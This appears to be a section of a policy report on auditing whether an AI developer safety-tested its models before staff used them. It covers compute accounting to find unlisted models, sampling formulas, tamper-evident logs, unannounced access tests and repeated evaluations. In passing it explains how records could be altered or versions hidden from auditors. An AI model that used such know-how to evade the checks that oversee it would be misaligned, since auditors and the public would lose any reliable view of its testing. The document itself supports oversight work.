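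#### Building the inventory

The auditor should start with records of which machines trained models, which machines ran them for staff, and what the company paid outside cloud providers, rather than with the safety team's list of evaluated models. The team would have evaluated most of the models on its own list, but the list would omit a model that another team started using without telling anyone.

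Auditors can use computing records to check whether a developer has left a model out of its disclosures. Suppose a developer used 1,000 units of computing last year, and its records tie 930 of them to known models and experiments. If training a model above the threshold takes at least 100 units, the remaining 70 could not have produced one from scratch. If it takes only 20, they could have produced three, and the auditor needs to find out how they were used.

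Adapting an existing model takes much less computing, so this comparison may miss adapted versions. The auditor can look for them in the records of which versions answered staff requests. Brundage and colleagues warn that accounting for all of a company's computing is technically hard, and that auditors at the lower assurance levels will probably have to take some claims on trust. A list built this way would still be harder to manipulate than one from the safety team, because anyone manipulating it would also have to change bills and machine records.

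#### Choosing cases

A developer may have only a few models that it trained from scratch above the threshold, and the auditor should check all of them. Adapted versions may number in the hundreds, so the auditor can draw a random sample. If a share *p* of the cases are violations and the auditor draws *n* cases, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of cases are violations, each draw has a 95% chance of missing them. The chance that 59 draws all miss is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 1% of cases are violations, the auditor needs 299 draws for the same chance.

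The formula assumes a very long list. On a list of 200 cases with ten violations, 51 draws are enough, because the auditor never draws the same case twice.

If all 59 cases are clean, the auditor can be fairly confident that violations make up less than 5% of the list, but cannot conclude that there are none. If one of 200 versions went untested, a random sample of 59 would have only about a 30% chance of including it, and that version could be the most dangerous. The auditor should therefore also choose some cases because they are risky, such as versions with internet access or weaker safeguards.

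An auditor who samples from a developer's inventory cannot find violations among versions the inventory omits. If the developer lists 200 versions and tested every one, but staff also used 20 unlisted versions that nobody tested, about 9% of all versions violate the commitment to test. An auditor who examined all 200 listed versions would find no violations.

#### Inspecting dated records

For each version, the auditor compares the time somebody approved the test results with the time of the first request from outside the testing team. If the approval came on March 12 and an engineer outside that team first used the model on March 9, the developer broke its promise, even if the model passed every test.

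A tamper-evident log makes it easier to detect if someone changes a date afterwards. In a common design, each entry contains a digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. The developer could recalculate the whole chain, so an outsider should regularly receive a copy of the latest fingerprint.

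An auditor can use a tamper-evident log to check that nobody altered an entry, but the entry may have been false when it was written. The log also omits work done on unconnected systems, so the auditor must still compare it with the computing records. Brundage and colleagues list tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure under AAL-4, but a developer could log test approvals and first uses this way much sooner.

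The auditor can also test the control by asking an employee to try to open a harmless dummy model marked "untested." If the system lets the employee open it, the promise depends on staff remembering the rule. Running the test without warning also helps keep the audit from becoming a ritual in which the company prepares the same records every year.

#### Repeating some tests

A complete record can still contain a wrong result. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. They need nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. AI models can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor and developer should agree beforehand on how large a difference between their results would count as a problem.

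If a safety test is badly designed, repeating it will only confirm the misleading result. For example, a biology test may measure textbook knowledge when the danger is that the model could guide someone through making a weapon. To find this means-ends gap, the auditor needs specialists who can judge the developer's tests and run harder ones. The harder tests don't need to cover every case in the sample, because one poor test may have produced hundreds of reassuring results.

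#### Following up

When the auditor finds a model that was run without required safety tests, the developer should test it and find out why nobody had done so. If, for example, a research team can start models on its own cluster without notifying the safety staff, testing only the model in the audit sample leaves the team free to run others untested. The auditor should look for other models from the same cluster, set a date for closing the gap, and try to start an untested model there once the developer says the gap is closed. The next audit should begin with every finding that is still open.
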